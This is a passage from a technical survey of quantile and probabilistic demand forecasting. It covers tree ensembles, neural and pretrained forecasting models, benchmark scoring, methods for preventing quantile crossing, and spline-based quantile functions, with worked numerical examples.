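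To predict tomorrow's demand, an ordinary random forest finds tomorrow's leaf in every tree, averages the past outcomes in each leaf, and then averages over the trees. The result is a weighted average of past outcomes. Nicolai Meinshausen proposed quantile regression forests in 2006, which use the same weights to estimate the whole distribution:

wᵢ(x) = average over all trees of (1 / size of x's leaf if day i is in that leaf, otherwise 0)

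F(y | x) = sum of wᵢ(x) over the past days with outcome at or below y

Here is a forest with only two trees. Tomorrow's leaf contains two past days in tree 1 and four in tree 2.

| Past demand | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average weight | F(y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 68 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
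| 85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The 0.1 quantile is 50, the median is 60 and the 0.9 quantile is 85. An ordinary random forest would forecast the weighted mean, 65.4.

A quantile regression forest can estimate every quantile level from one fit, and the quantiles are always in order because they come from a single cumulative distribution function. But the forest can't forecast a value above the highest past outcome, so if a product's sales are growing, the trend has to be removed first.

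Another weakness is that the splitting rule depends only on means. If a promotion makes demand more erratic without changing its average, a split on promotions barely reduces the squared error, so the forest may never make that split. The generalised random forests of Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2019) can use a splitting rule designed for quantiles.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. For quantiles, it minimises the pinball loss directly. The algorithm starts with the same forecast for every day, usually the sample quantile, and then repeats these steps a few hundred times:

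1. Give each past day a number for the direction in which its forecast should move: τ if the outcome is above the current forecast, and −(1 − τ) otherwise. This is the slope of the pinball loss with its sign reversed.
2. Fit a small tree to these numbers, so that each leaf groups days that need a similar correction.
3. In each leaf, find the τ quantile of the remaining errors and add a small fraction of it, such as a tenth, to the forecast for those days.

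Step 3 goes back to the errors because the numbers from step 1 give only the direction of a miss and not its size.

Suppose the ten demands from 42 to 85 are from ten past days, and the three busiest, with 60, 68 and 85 units, fell on weekends. At level 0.9 the starting forecast is 68. The first tree separates weekdays from weekends. Demand on all seven weekdays is below the forecast, and the 0.9 quantile of their errors is −13, so the weekday forecast falls by 1.3 to 66.7. The weekend errors are −8, 0 and 17, with a 0.9 quantile of 17, so the weekend forecast rises by 1.7 to 69.7. If later trees keep making this split, the forecasts approach 55 and 85, the 0.9 quantiles of the two groups. Stopping earlier is usually better because the 85 comes from a single day.

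A forecaster who wants nine levels can fit nine separate models. Each model can then have its own settings, but training takes nine times the computation and the predicted quantiles can cross. The alternative is to train one model with a multi-quantile loss, which averages the pinball loss over all the levels. In CatBoost, a widely used boosting library that offers this loss, each leaf holds a value for every level, and all levels share the same splits. This takes less computation, but training can choose a split that slightly helps the middle levels over one that matters only for the 0.9 quantile.

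*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that boosted trees took top places in the 2020 M5 retail competition and were until recently the default choice. Part of their appeal is that they take an ordinary table as input, so promotions or weather can be added as columns without changing the method.

### A network with one output per level and horizon

A neural network can produce all 21 numbers in one calculation. An early example is the Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster, which Amazon researchers published in 2017. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which processes the history one day at a time. After each day, it updates its state, a list of numbers that summarises the series so far.

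The decoder has two small networks. The first takes the state and everything known about the coming week, such as planned promotions, and outputs a summary for each day and one for the whole week. The second uses a day's summary, the week's summary and that day's known inputs to predict that day's quantiles, with the same parameters for every day.

Training minimises the sum of the pinball losses over all levels and horizons. The network forecasts from every day in the history, not only the last, a technique called forking sequences. Three years of daily sales then provide about 1,000 training forecasts in one pass. All products share the same parameters, so a product with a short history can benefit from patterns in the others.

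Other recurrent forecasters of the period, such as DeepAR, output the parameters of a chosen distribution and simulate future paths from it. Predicting the quantiles directly makes the simulation unnecessary. Meyer and colleagues point out that each network of either kind fits only one data set, so a new data set or a different number of input variables requires retraining.

### Direct forecasts and forecasts fed back in

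The 2017 network uses direct multi-step forecasting, which means it predicts day seven from today's information without using its forecasts for days one to six. The alternative is recursive (or autoregressive) forecasting, in which a model predicts one step, treats the prediction as an observation, and predicts the next step. A recursive model needs fewer outputs and can forecast any number of steps ahead, but its errors can compound. Quantiles make recursive forecasting harder because the model predicts several values for tomorrow and must continue from one of them.

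Suppose demand is 50 today and changes each day by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The table compares the correct 0.9 quantile with the results of two recursive shortcuts.

| Method | One day ahead | Seven days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct 0.9 quantile | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| Feed back the median | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Feed back the 0.9 quantile | 62.8 | 139.7 |

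Feeding back the median assumes that demand will match the median forecast on each of the first six days. The resulting 0.9 quantile forecast for day seven, 62.8, is too low, because demand will be at or below it only 69% of the time. Feeding back the 0.9 quantile assumes seven unusually large increases in a row.

A recursive model can avoid both errors by simulation. It draws a random value for tomorrow from its predictive distribution, continues from that value, and repeats this for many paths. The results depend on the number of paths. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, reran Toto, a pretrained model that forecasts by simulation. Its errors differed from the published ones by 5.5% when they used a single forecast per series, and by at most 0.02% when they used the median of 256 simulated paths.

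A direct model needs no simulation, because its training loss compares the day-seven quantile with the actual demand on day seven. However, it can only forecast up to a fixed horizon, so recent models often forecast in long blocks and use recursion only beyond the first block. Timestral, a pretrained model from the French company Mistral, forecasts up to 1,024 time steps at once. For longer horizons, it feeds the medians of one block into the next (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026, *Timestral*), so the problem in the table can return after step 1,024.

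### Scaling the series

Without scaling, products that sell in the thousands would dominate a network's training loss, just as they dominate an average score. The usual remedy is to subtract a series' mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ. In their first report on Amazon's pretrained model, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, add a transformation that compresses extreme values:

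z = sinh⁻¹((y − μ) / σ)

The inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹, is nearly a straight line close to zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. If past demand has mean μ = 50 and standard deviation σ = 10, a demand of 85 becomes z = sinh⁻¹((85 − 50)/10) = 1.97, and a demand of 185 becomes 3.30. Without sinh⁻¹, these values would be 3.5 and 13.5, and the day with a demand of 185 would have far more influence on training. The model predicts quantiles of z and converts them back with y = μ + σ · sinh(z). As with logarithms, the quantiles convert back exactly.

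The choice of days for calculating μ and σ matters because many networks learn from forecasts at every point of a long series in one pass. If μ is calculated over the whole series, it contains information about the values that the network is supposed to predict. For example, a jump in demand in the final month raises the mean that scales all the earlier months.

In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) compared three ways to normalize a series, using a network with 300 million parameters. They scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, of its opening stretch, or of everything up to the current point, each with and without sinh⁻¹. Whole-series scaling reached the lowest training loss but not the best forecasts on about 115,000 test signals. The best results came from running statistics with sinh⁻¹ and from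 the opening stretch without it. The opening stretch did best with 128 steps of history, and running statistics did best with longer histories.

### Pretrained models with quantile outputs

Most recent pretrained forecasting models scale the series, forecast many steps at once, output several quantiles and train with the pinball loss. Meyer and colleagues observe that the field is converging on fixed quantile levels because predicting them is simpler and takes less computation than sampling.

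Timestral, for example, cuts the scaled history into patches of 32 time steps and converts each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the largest version. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then exchanges information between the vectors. Each future patch starts as a placeholder vector, which the Transformer fills in from the history. The output layer, a small two-layer network, converts each filled placeholder into 32 × 21 = 672 numbers, one for each time step and quantile level. It produces the median directly and computes the other quantiles by adding or subtracting positive steps, so the quantiles cannot cross. Finally, the model reverses the scaling.

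The main models predict these levels:

- Chronos-2 (Amazon, October 2025) predicts 21 levels: 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 0.99. Its output layer is a small network with a shortcut connection, and it produces the quantiles of all future patches in one pass.
- Timestral (October 2026) predicts the same 21 levels. It comes in four sizes, from 5 to 209 million parameters.
- TiRex (from the Austrian company NXAI, May 2025) predicts the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. It uses a recurrent network in place of a Transformer.
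- Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) also predicts 0.1 to 0.9 for each future step, as *Moirai 2.0* (2025) explains. It forecasts each series separately, even when several belong together.
- TimesFM 2.5 (Google, September 2025) predicts the same nine levels alongside a point forecast. Its successor TimesFM-3 forecasts several related series in one pass, according to Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, the announcement of August 2026.

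Ansari and colleagues included the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles to cover rare events better, which helps with risk management and detecting anomalies. If shortages are so costly that a shop needs the 0.95 quantile, it can't get that directly from a model whose highest quantile is 0.9.

These models also need training on long horizons. TiRex introduced contiguous patch masking, which hides several consecutive patches so that the network has to forecast all of them from the data before them. TimesFM-3 uses it too. Petralia and colleagues object that this also removes the hidden patches from the history used for later forecasts in the same series. Timestral keeps the observed patches and adds separate placeholders for forecasting them, which roughly doubles the number of vectors during training.

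It is unclear how much such design choices matter. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, built a deliberately plain Transformer with patches and a quantile output layer. With a good mix of real and artificial training data, they could not distinguish its accuracy statistically from that of Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5. Richer training data improved the results more than a larger network did. Longer histories also helped: extending the input from 2,048 to 8,192 steps lowered the benchmark CRPS from 0.500 to 0.480. (The model in that last test had trained on data related to 23 of the 97 test cases, but this applied equally to every length.)

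The training data should matter especially for quantiles because many kinds of process could have produced a short history, and a pretrained model's uncertainty reflects the mix of processes in its training data. Petralia and colleagues note that too much unpredictable variation in that mix widens the forecasts even for regular series, while too little makes the model overconfident. Mistral trained Timestral first on artificial series, then for a shorter time on a mixture of real and artificial ones.

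An extended *Chronos-2* paper (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compares Chronos-2 with the older designs on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, many with several related series or extra input variables. Models are scored by skill, the average percentage by which they improve on repeating the last season. On quantile forecasts, Chronos-2 beat the best network trained for the task by 15.1 percentage points. On median forecasts, it beat the best task-specific model, CatBoost, by 11.8 points. The boosted trees fared worse on quantiles than on medians. Chronos-2's share of wins in head-to-head comparisons exceeded CatBoost's by 34 points for medians and 55 points for quantiles. Amazon developed Chronos-2 and ran these tests itself, but the margins are large.

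### How GIFT-Eval computes CRPS

The benchmark with the most entries is GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce researchers released in 2024. It has 97 test cases, each a data set at one sampling frequency and one horizon. Although it reports a CRPS, it evaluates forecasts at only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The calculation comes from the software library GluonTS, as *TW3Cast* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, confirms. For each test case it is

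score = average over the nine levels of [2 · (sum of pinball losses) / (sum of absolute outcomes)]

The sums run over all series and time steps in the case. Dividing by the total size of the outcomes removes the units, but larger series within a case still have more weight in the result.

In the ten-value demand example, the nine quantiles are 42, 45, 47, 49, 50, 52, 55, 60 and 68. If demand turns out to be 60, their pinball losses add up to 27.2. Twice the average loss is 6.04 units, compared with an exact CRPS of 4.97, and dividing 6.04 by the demand of 60 gives a score of 0.10. The nine-level figure tends to be too high because the average leaves out the outermost levels, where the expected loss is smallest. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, it exceeds the exact CRPS by about 9%. This affects all models similarly, so it has little effect on comparisons. More importantly, the score leaves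 out the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles of Chronos-2 and Timestral, so it doesn't measure their accuracy.

GIFT-Eval then divides each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score, which comes from repeating the value from one season earlier, and takes the geometric mean over the 97 cases. A result of 0.45 means an error 55% lower than the naive one. With a geometric mean, a 10% reduction in error counts the same in an easy case as in a hard one.

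### Standings in autumn 2026

In September 2026, TimesFM-3 led a comparison of pretrained models with a CRPS of 0.4557. The comparison appeared in *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), an announcement by a competitor, The Forecasting Company. A month later Timestral took the lead, ranking first among 83 comparable pretrained entries according to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026). The table shows selected scores from Timestral's technical report, as of 15 October 2026. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, measures only the median forecast's error. Lower is better for both CRPS and MASE.

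| Model | Developer | CRPS | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 0.446 | 0.658 |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 0.452 | 0.661 |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| TiRex | NXAI | 0.489 | 0.716 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google | 0.490 | 0.705 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 0.516 | 0.728 |

The public leaderboard includes systems that select or combine several forecasters for each series. According to Sikder and Pillutla, such systems held all of the top ten places on 7 September 2026. In November, Timestral was 11th. The leaderboard stopped sorting by CRPS in August 2025 and now sorts by average rank on MASE, so a model's place depends on its median forecasts and not on its other quantiles.

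Small differences in these standings mean little. Many of the 97 cases come from the same data, and Sikder and Pillutla count only 28 independent data sets. They calculate that two entries must differ by about 6.8 average rank places for a test to reliably detect the difference, while neighbours in the September top ten were typically 0.9 apart. For the geometric mean of MASE, the threshold is about 5%. Timestral's 1.4% lead over TimesFM-3 is below this threshold, while its leads over Chronos-2 (6%) and Moirai 2.0 (11%) are above it and more likely to be real.

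The amount of history also affects the results. Sikder and Pillutla cut the input of four models to 512 time steps on the 70 cases with long enough series. The error rose by 15.3% for TimesFM 2.5 and for Toto, and by 6.2% for Moirai 2.0. It rose by 2.7% for Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model, which was not statistically significant. The errors of the top ten models spanned only 11.8% on the same cases, so a user with short records should test the models at that length before relying on the ranking.

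## Quantile crossing and how it is prevented

The temperature lines 22 + x at level 0.1 and 18 + 2x at level 0.9 cross at 4 degrees. At 0 degrees they give 22 units at level 0.1 and 18 units at level 0.9. Demand would then be at most 18 with probability 0.9 but at most 22 with probability only 0.1, so the probability of a demand between 18 and 22 would be −0.8, which is impossible. The forecast is also useless for decisions, because its 80% interval is −4 units wide and a shop following the newsvendor rule would order less as shortages became more expensive.

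### Where crossings occur

Any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere, so what matters is whether they meet at inputs the forecaster will use. Crossings are most likely at the edges of the data and beyond, where few past days or none determine the lines. They are also more likely between neighbouring levels. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) derives an upper limit on the probability that two estimated quantiles cross:

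p · exp(−m² / (2p²v²))

Here p is the number of coefficients, m is the gap between the true quantiles, and v² is the variance of the estimation errors. Sparse data raise v. Neighbouring levels have a small m. In the ten-value demand example, the 0.5 and 0.6 quantiles are 2 units apart, while the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 26 apart. Errors at neighbouring levels are similar, which reduces v, but usually not by enough to offset the smaller m.

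Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish crossings caused by sampling error from those caused by a wrong model. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but a wrong model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, can produce quantile curves that cross no matter how much data is used.

Crossings can be very common. In *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, Chang (2025) estimates 100 quantiles of students' test scores given their earlier scores, and writes that more than 80% of observations can have a crossing, meaning at least one neighbouring pair of quantiles is out of order. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) instead measures the share of quantiles that sorting would move. The two rates aren't comparable, because a student with one swapped pair counts fully in Chang's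 rate, though sorting would move only 2% of that student's quantiles.

### Sorting the outputs

The simplest remedy is to sort the model's estimated quantiles into ascending order, without changing the model. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive this method by simulation. They draw a random level between 0 and 1, look up the estimated quantile at that level, and repeat. The draws form a proper distribution whatever the shape of the estimated curve, so their quantiles are always in order. On a fine grid of equally spaced levels, taking the quantiles of these draws is the same as sorting the estimates. They also prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original was, for any sample size and any estimation method.

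A forecaster never sees the true curve, only outcomes. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, prove that sorting also lowers the total pinball loss for any outcome, provided there is something to sort. The proof is short if the loss at level τ is written as

L(y, q) = τ · (y − q) + max(q − y, 0)

Suppose the lower level τ₁ has the higher value a, and the higher level τ₂ has the lower value b. Swapping the values leaves the sum of the two max terms unchanged, because they don't depend on the level. The sum of the other terms changes

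from τ₁ · (y − a) + τ₂ · (y − b)

to τ₁ · (y − b) + τ₂ · (y − a)

The outcome y cancels in the difference, and the saving is

(τ₂ − τ₁) · (a − b)

Swapping two crossed forecasts always lowers their total pinball loss, by the gap between the levels times the gap between the values. For example, suppose the outcome is 50 and the forecasts are 52 at level 0.5 and 49 at level 0.6. The losses are 1.0 and 0.6, a total of 1.6. After the swap they are 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.3, so the total falls by 0.3, which equals 0.1 × 3. A longer list can be sorted by swapping out-of-order neighbours until none remain, and every swap lowers the total.

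The same argument explains why separately fitted lines stay in order near the centre of the data. If the 0.9 line were lower than the 0.1 line on average over the past days, swapping the two lines would reduce their combined loss. That is impossible, because each line already has the lowest loss at its own level. If the lines are straight, the 0.9 line therefore cannot be below the 0.1 line at the average temperature.

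The guarantee covers only the sum over levels, so the loss at a single level can rise. In the example, the loss at level 0.6 rose from 0.6 to 0.8. If the 0.6 forecast was right and the 0.5 forecast was wrong, a shop that orders by the 0.6 quantile is worse off after sorting. The guarantee can also fail when levels have unequal weights, because the proof weights them equally.

Sorting is not the only way to repair a finished forecast. Isotonic projection finds the ordered list closest to the original, which for a single crossed pair means replacing both values with their average. A running maximum raises each value to the highest value at any lower level. The table compares them on the same pair of forecasts:

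| Repair | Level 0.5 | Level 0.6 | Total loss, outcome 50 | Total loss, outcome 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52 | 49 | 1.60 | 10.60 |
| Sorting | 49 | 52 | 1.30 | 10.30 |
| Isotonic projection | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| Running maximum | 52 | 52 | 1.80 | 8.80 |

Sorting and projection both give a lower loss than the crossed forecast for either outcome, and Fakoor and colleagues prove that this is always the case. The running maximum has no such guarantee, and here it increases the loss when the outcome is 50.

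The choice between sorting and projection is less clear. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, favour projection because it changes the original forecast least. In their forecasts of the next day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices for 12 stocks, projection removed every crossing in the test data. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting because projection gives neighbouring levels the same value, while true quantile curves usually rise steeply. In their simulation, modelled on the earnings of Vietnam veterans and other men, sorting reduced the largest error in the veterans' quantile curve by 14% and projection by 13%. The average error fell by 3% with sorting and 2% with projection. For the much larger group of non-veterans, neither method changed the average error.

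### Constraints inside the linear programme

A forecaster can also rule out crossings while fitting. The joint version of quantile regression combines the linear programmes for all levels into one. For every past day i and every pair of neighbouring levels τ₁ < τ₂, it adds the constraint

a(τ₁) + b(τ₁) · xᵢ ≤ a(τ₂) + b(τ₂) · xᵢ

The constraints apply only at the inputs that the forecaster lists. If straight lines are in order at two temperatures, they are in order at every temperature in between, so when temperature is the only input, listing the coldest and hottest days is enough. But if the records run from 10 to 30 degrees, the lines 22 + x and 18 + 2x satisfy every constraint and are still in the wrong order at 0 degrees. Fakoor and colleagues note that the forecaster can add future inputs to the list if they are known at the time of fitting. Sorting needs no list, because it works on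 whatever the model outputs.

Constraints make the levels share information, which can improve accuracy. The main obstacle is the size of the problem. With 70,000 students, 100 levels and ten coefficients per level, Chang counts 1,000 parameters and nearly 7 million constraints, and the time a standard solver needs can grow with the cube of students times levels. Chang instead uses the gradient of a slightly smoothed pinball loss and adds a penalty for each violated constraint, raising the penalty until the violations almost vanish. This took five to ten minutes for more than 70,000 students.

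### The objection to sorting

Chang objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original loss, that sorting amounts to reconstruction when most cases need correction, and that the underlying model was invalid before sorting.

On the training data, separately fitted lines have the lowest total loss of any set of straight lines, including lines constrained not to cross. Sorting their estimates lowers the loss further. The sorted estimates are not the best set of straight lines, but only because they are no longer straight lines, so this is a weak objection to sorting.

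Sorting also did better in Chang's own simulation, which has 3,000 observations, 100 levels, 20 repetitions and known true quantiles. The typical error was 1.12 points for the sorted estimates and 3.56 for the constrained ones. Chang considers the difference acceptable because the measurement error of such tests is around 10 to 15 points. The true quantiles in this simulation never cross, so exact constraints should add little error, and much of the gap probably comes from the approximate solver.

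The concern about a faulty model is better founded. At 0 degrees, sorting turns the crossed forecast into an interval from 18 to 22. The sorted forecast is in order and has lower loss than the crossed one, but it is not necessarily good. Its width of 4 units only reflects how far the two lines have moved apart beyond their crossing point, and the data don't support either line there.

Chernozhukov and colleagues call a crossing that would persist with unlimited data an obvious sign of a wrong model, and recommend more flexible formulas. They also propose a test: draw a confidence band around the original curve and reject the model if the sorted curve leaves the band anywhere. In their earnings data, the sorted curve for non-veterans stayed inside its band, so sampling error was the likely cause of the crossings. A forecaster who counts crossings before sorting can be warned of a possibly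 wrong model and still get the lower loss that sorting gives.

### Penalties during training

A neural network has no linear programme to constrain, but its training loss can include a charge for crossings. Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation*, add this term for every pair of neighbouring levels:

c · [max(0, ε + lower-level forecast − higher-level forecast)]²

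The penalty is zero when the higher-level forecast exceeds the lower-level one by at least ε. They set c to 1,000 and ε to 0, and forecast 99 quantiles of hourly output at ten wind farms with data from a 2014 energy forecasting competition. Their average pinball loss was 0.042, compared with 0.038 for the winning team, which had prepared many more input variables by hand. This shows that a model with a strong penalty can still be accurate, but not that the penalty caused the accuracy.

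A single margin ε for all levels may not suit the data, since quantiles are usually further apart in the tails than in the middle. Fakoor and colleagues set a separate margin for each pair of levels, proportional to the distance between the same two quantiles of a simple model's past errors. For networks that take the quantile level as an input, Shen, Jiao and colleagues (*Nonparametric Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks*, 2024) penalise any decrease in the forecast as the level rises.

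A penalty discourages quantiles from crossing at the training inputs but doesn't guarantee that they won't cross at new ones. Because some quantiles may still cross, as Brando, Gimeno and Vitrià (2022) note in *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative*, Fakoor and colleagues combine the penalty with sorting.

Sorting can also be part of the network during training. Decke, Jenß and colleagues (*An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network*, 2024) compared a network that had a sorting layer with an otherwise identical one that didn't. They trained each 1,000 times to predict 19 quantiles for an engineering design problem. The network with sorting needed a median of 64 passes through the data to reach a set loss, compared with 75 without sorting, and was faster in 995 of the runs. On nine simulated data sets, the two were about equally accurate. The proof above doesn't cover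 this use of sorting, because the layer changes what the network learns.

### A base value plus positive increments

The most common design in recent networks makes crossings impossible. Like Timestral, these networks start from a base value such as the median, then add a positive step for each higher level and subtract one for each lower level. In the demand example, the median is 50 and the steps to levels 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are 2, 3, 5 and 8, which gives 52, 55, 60 and 68.

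The base can also be the average of all the quantiles, as in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025). For the three quantiles 42, 50 and 68, the average is 53.3 and the gaps are 8 and 18. The lowest quantile is then 53.3 − (2 × 8 + 18)/3 = 42, and adding the gaps in turn gives 50 and 68.

A network's raw outputs can be negative, so a function has to make the gaps between quantiles positive. Shen, Dai and colleagues use g + 1 when the raw output g is zero or more and eᵍ when it is negative, so the result is always above zero. They warn against the simpler max(g, 0) because it can make a gap exactly zero, giving two levels the same value, which is almost never right for a continuous quantity such as temperature. The slope of max(g, 0) is also zero for negative g, so there is no gradient through it to reopen the gap during training.

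Errors in the increments accumulate along the chain. If the first step is 5 instead of 2, the forecasts at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 become 55, 58, 63 and 71, all 3 units too high. With separate outputs, the same mistake would affect only the 0.6 quantile. If the steps had independent errors of equal size, the error from ten steps would be about 3.2 times the error from one. Training on all levels together should offset part of this, since the network can learn steps whose errors cancel. Starting from the middle quantile also helps, because with 21 levels the longest chain has ten steps, compared with 20 when starting from the lowest. Yu and colleagues note that a model trained to output the quantiles directly needs retraining to use increments, because its outputs then have a different meaning. Sorting and projection work on any existing model.

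Other designs build the order into the network's internal layers. The monotone network that Decke and colleagues use for comparison takes the quantile level as an input and keeps all weights acting on it positive, so a higher level can only raise the forecast. It needs a separate calculation for each level, and it was less accurate than the sorting network on eight of the nine simulated data sets, though the two ran on different software. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) describes a non-crossing layer that fits before the output layer of any network. Monotone splines, covered in the next section, keep a whole quantile curve in order.

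A guarantee built into the network covers only its direct outputs. Calibration methods that later adjust each level separately can bring crossings back.

### How accurate non-crossing networks are

*Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) tests three non-crossing networks on survival times, many of which are incomplete because the patient was still alive when observation ended. The simulations cover 27 settings, nine for each of three distributions, and the pinball loss includes a correction for the incomplete records. None of the networks produced any crossings.

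The accuracy of the three new networks depended on the distribution. One of them had the lowest loss in seven of nine Weibull settings and six of nine gamma settings, where the inputs change the shape of the distribution as well as its centre. A random survival forest, the version of a random forest for such records, was best in eight of the nine Gaussian settings, but by a small margin. The best of the three new networks beat one earlier quantile network in all 27 settings and another in 26. These margins overstate the gain for a user who must pick one network in advance, because they compare the best of three with each single competitor.

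The accuracy gains in these experiments can't be attributed to the ordering alone, because the networks also differ from their competitors in other ways. Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying the different remedies to the same forecasting task. Projection was about as accurate as sorting, the running maximum and increment outputs, and it made significantly smaller corrections to the original forecasts.

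## Learning the whole quantile function

The networks described so far mostly return quantiles at levels chosen before training, but users often need a different level. If the shop's cost of being one unit short rises from 3 euros to 4, its best order moves from the 0.75 quantile to the 0.8 quantile. The level the wind producer needs changes every hour. A learned quantile function returns a quantile for any level the user asks for.

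A network can learn the whole quantile function in two ways. A curve-output network takes the history and outputs the parameters of a curve that gives the quantile at any level. A level-input network takes the history and a level, and outputs the quantile at that level.

### Linear splines

A linear spline is a curve made of straight pieces, and the levels at which the pieces start are its knots. Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs*, had a recurrent network output the parameters of a spline that never falls as the level rises. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, write the curve as

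Q(τ) = γ + Σ (βₗ − βₗ₋₁) · max(τ − dₗ, 0)

Here γ is the value at level 0, dₗ is the knot where piece l starts (with d₁ = 0), and βₗ is the slope of that piece (with β₀ = 0). If no slope is negative, quantiles can't cross, whatever the input.

Three pieces are enough to match the shop's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of 42, 50 and 68:

| Levels | Slope | Demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 40 to 50 |
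| 0.5 to 0.9 | 45 | 50 to 68 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 170 | 68 to 85 |

The 0.95 quantile is then 40 + 20 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.45 + 125 × 0.05 = 76.5. The first piece spreads a probability of 0.5 evenly over 10 units of demand, so its density is 0.05 per unit, or one divided by the slope of 20. A linear spline is therefore equivalent to a binned forecast whose bin edges can change with every forecast.

Slopes can't be negative, but they can decrease from one piece to the next. A bell-shaped forecast needs steep pieces at both ends and flatter ones in the middle. Van Belle and colleagues point out that a network that forces every change in slope to be non-negative could never produce a curve that flattens. They set negative slopes to zero instead. A zero slope gives two quantile levels the same value, which is reasonable for a product that sells nothing on many days.

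The network trains on CRPS, which has an exact formula for a linear spline. F is a straight line over each piece. Over a stretch of demand of width w where a straight line goes from a to b, the integral of its square is w · (a² + ab + b²) / 3. Suppose demand turns out to be 60. The spline reaches 60 at level 0.5 + 10/45 = 0.722, so there are four stretches:

| Demand | Line to square | From | To | Contribution |
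| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 to 50 | F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 50 to 60 | F | 0.5 | 0.722 | 3.776 |
| 60 to 68 | 1 − F | 0.278 | 0.1 | 0.307 |
| 68 to 85 | 1 − F | 0.1 | 0 | 0.057 |

The total is 4.97, which matches the original ten-value forecast's score to two decimals. If demand were 100, beyond the end of the curve, each of the 15 units above 85 would add 1 to the score. The loss therefore stays finite even for an outcome to which the spline assigns zero probability, whereas the log score would be infinite.

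In the 2019 design, the network also learns the knot positions. Park, Maddix and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, argue that this makes the spline too flexible to optimise efficiently and that accuracy suffers, especially in the tails. Van Belle and colleagues confirmed the problem in preliminary experiments, so they fix the knots in advance. Their spline has 30 pieces, with knots closer together near levels 0 and 1, where quantile curves usually bend most.

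### Incremental splines and their tails

Park and colleagues fix a list of levels and build the quantiles at those levels from a base value plus non-negative steps, as the non-crossing networks in the previous section do. The curve is a straight line between adjacent levels. With levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the shop's 0.75 quantile lies between its values of 50 at level 0.5 and 68 at level 0.9, at 50 + (0.25/0.4) × 18 = 61.25.

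Beyond the outermost levels they use an exponential tail. For any level τ above the last knot τₖ it is

Q(τ) = Q(τₖ₋₁) + s · ln[(1 − τₖ₋₁) / (1 − τ)]

s = [Q(τₖ) − Q(τₖ₋₁)] / ln[(1 − τₖ₋₁) / (1 − τₖ)]

The scale s makes the curve pass through the last two knots. For the shop, s = 18 / ln 5 = 11.2, and the 0.99 quantile is 50 + 11.2 × ln 50 = 93.8. Each time the probability above the quantile shrinks tenfold, the quantile rises by another 25.8 units. The same method in the lower tail gives a 0.01 quantile of 30.6.

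A more flexible version, the incremental spline quantile function, lets the network bend the curve between the fixed levels with extra knots and learn the scale of the tail. It can also use a generalised Pareto tail, the family that extreme value theory recommends for values far out:

Q(τ) = Q(τₖ) + (μ/η) · {[(1 − τₖ) / (1 − τ)]^η − 1}

The network outputs both the scale μ and the shape η, and a larger η means a fatter tail. The table compares three ways to continue the shop's curve above 68. The Pareto row uses μ = 11.2 and η = 0.5.

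| Tail above level 0.9 | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight piece ending at 85 | 76.5 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Exponential | 75.8 | 93.8 | 119.5 |
| Generalised Pareto | 77.3 | 116.4 | 269.3 |

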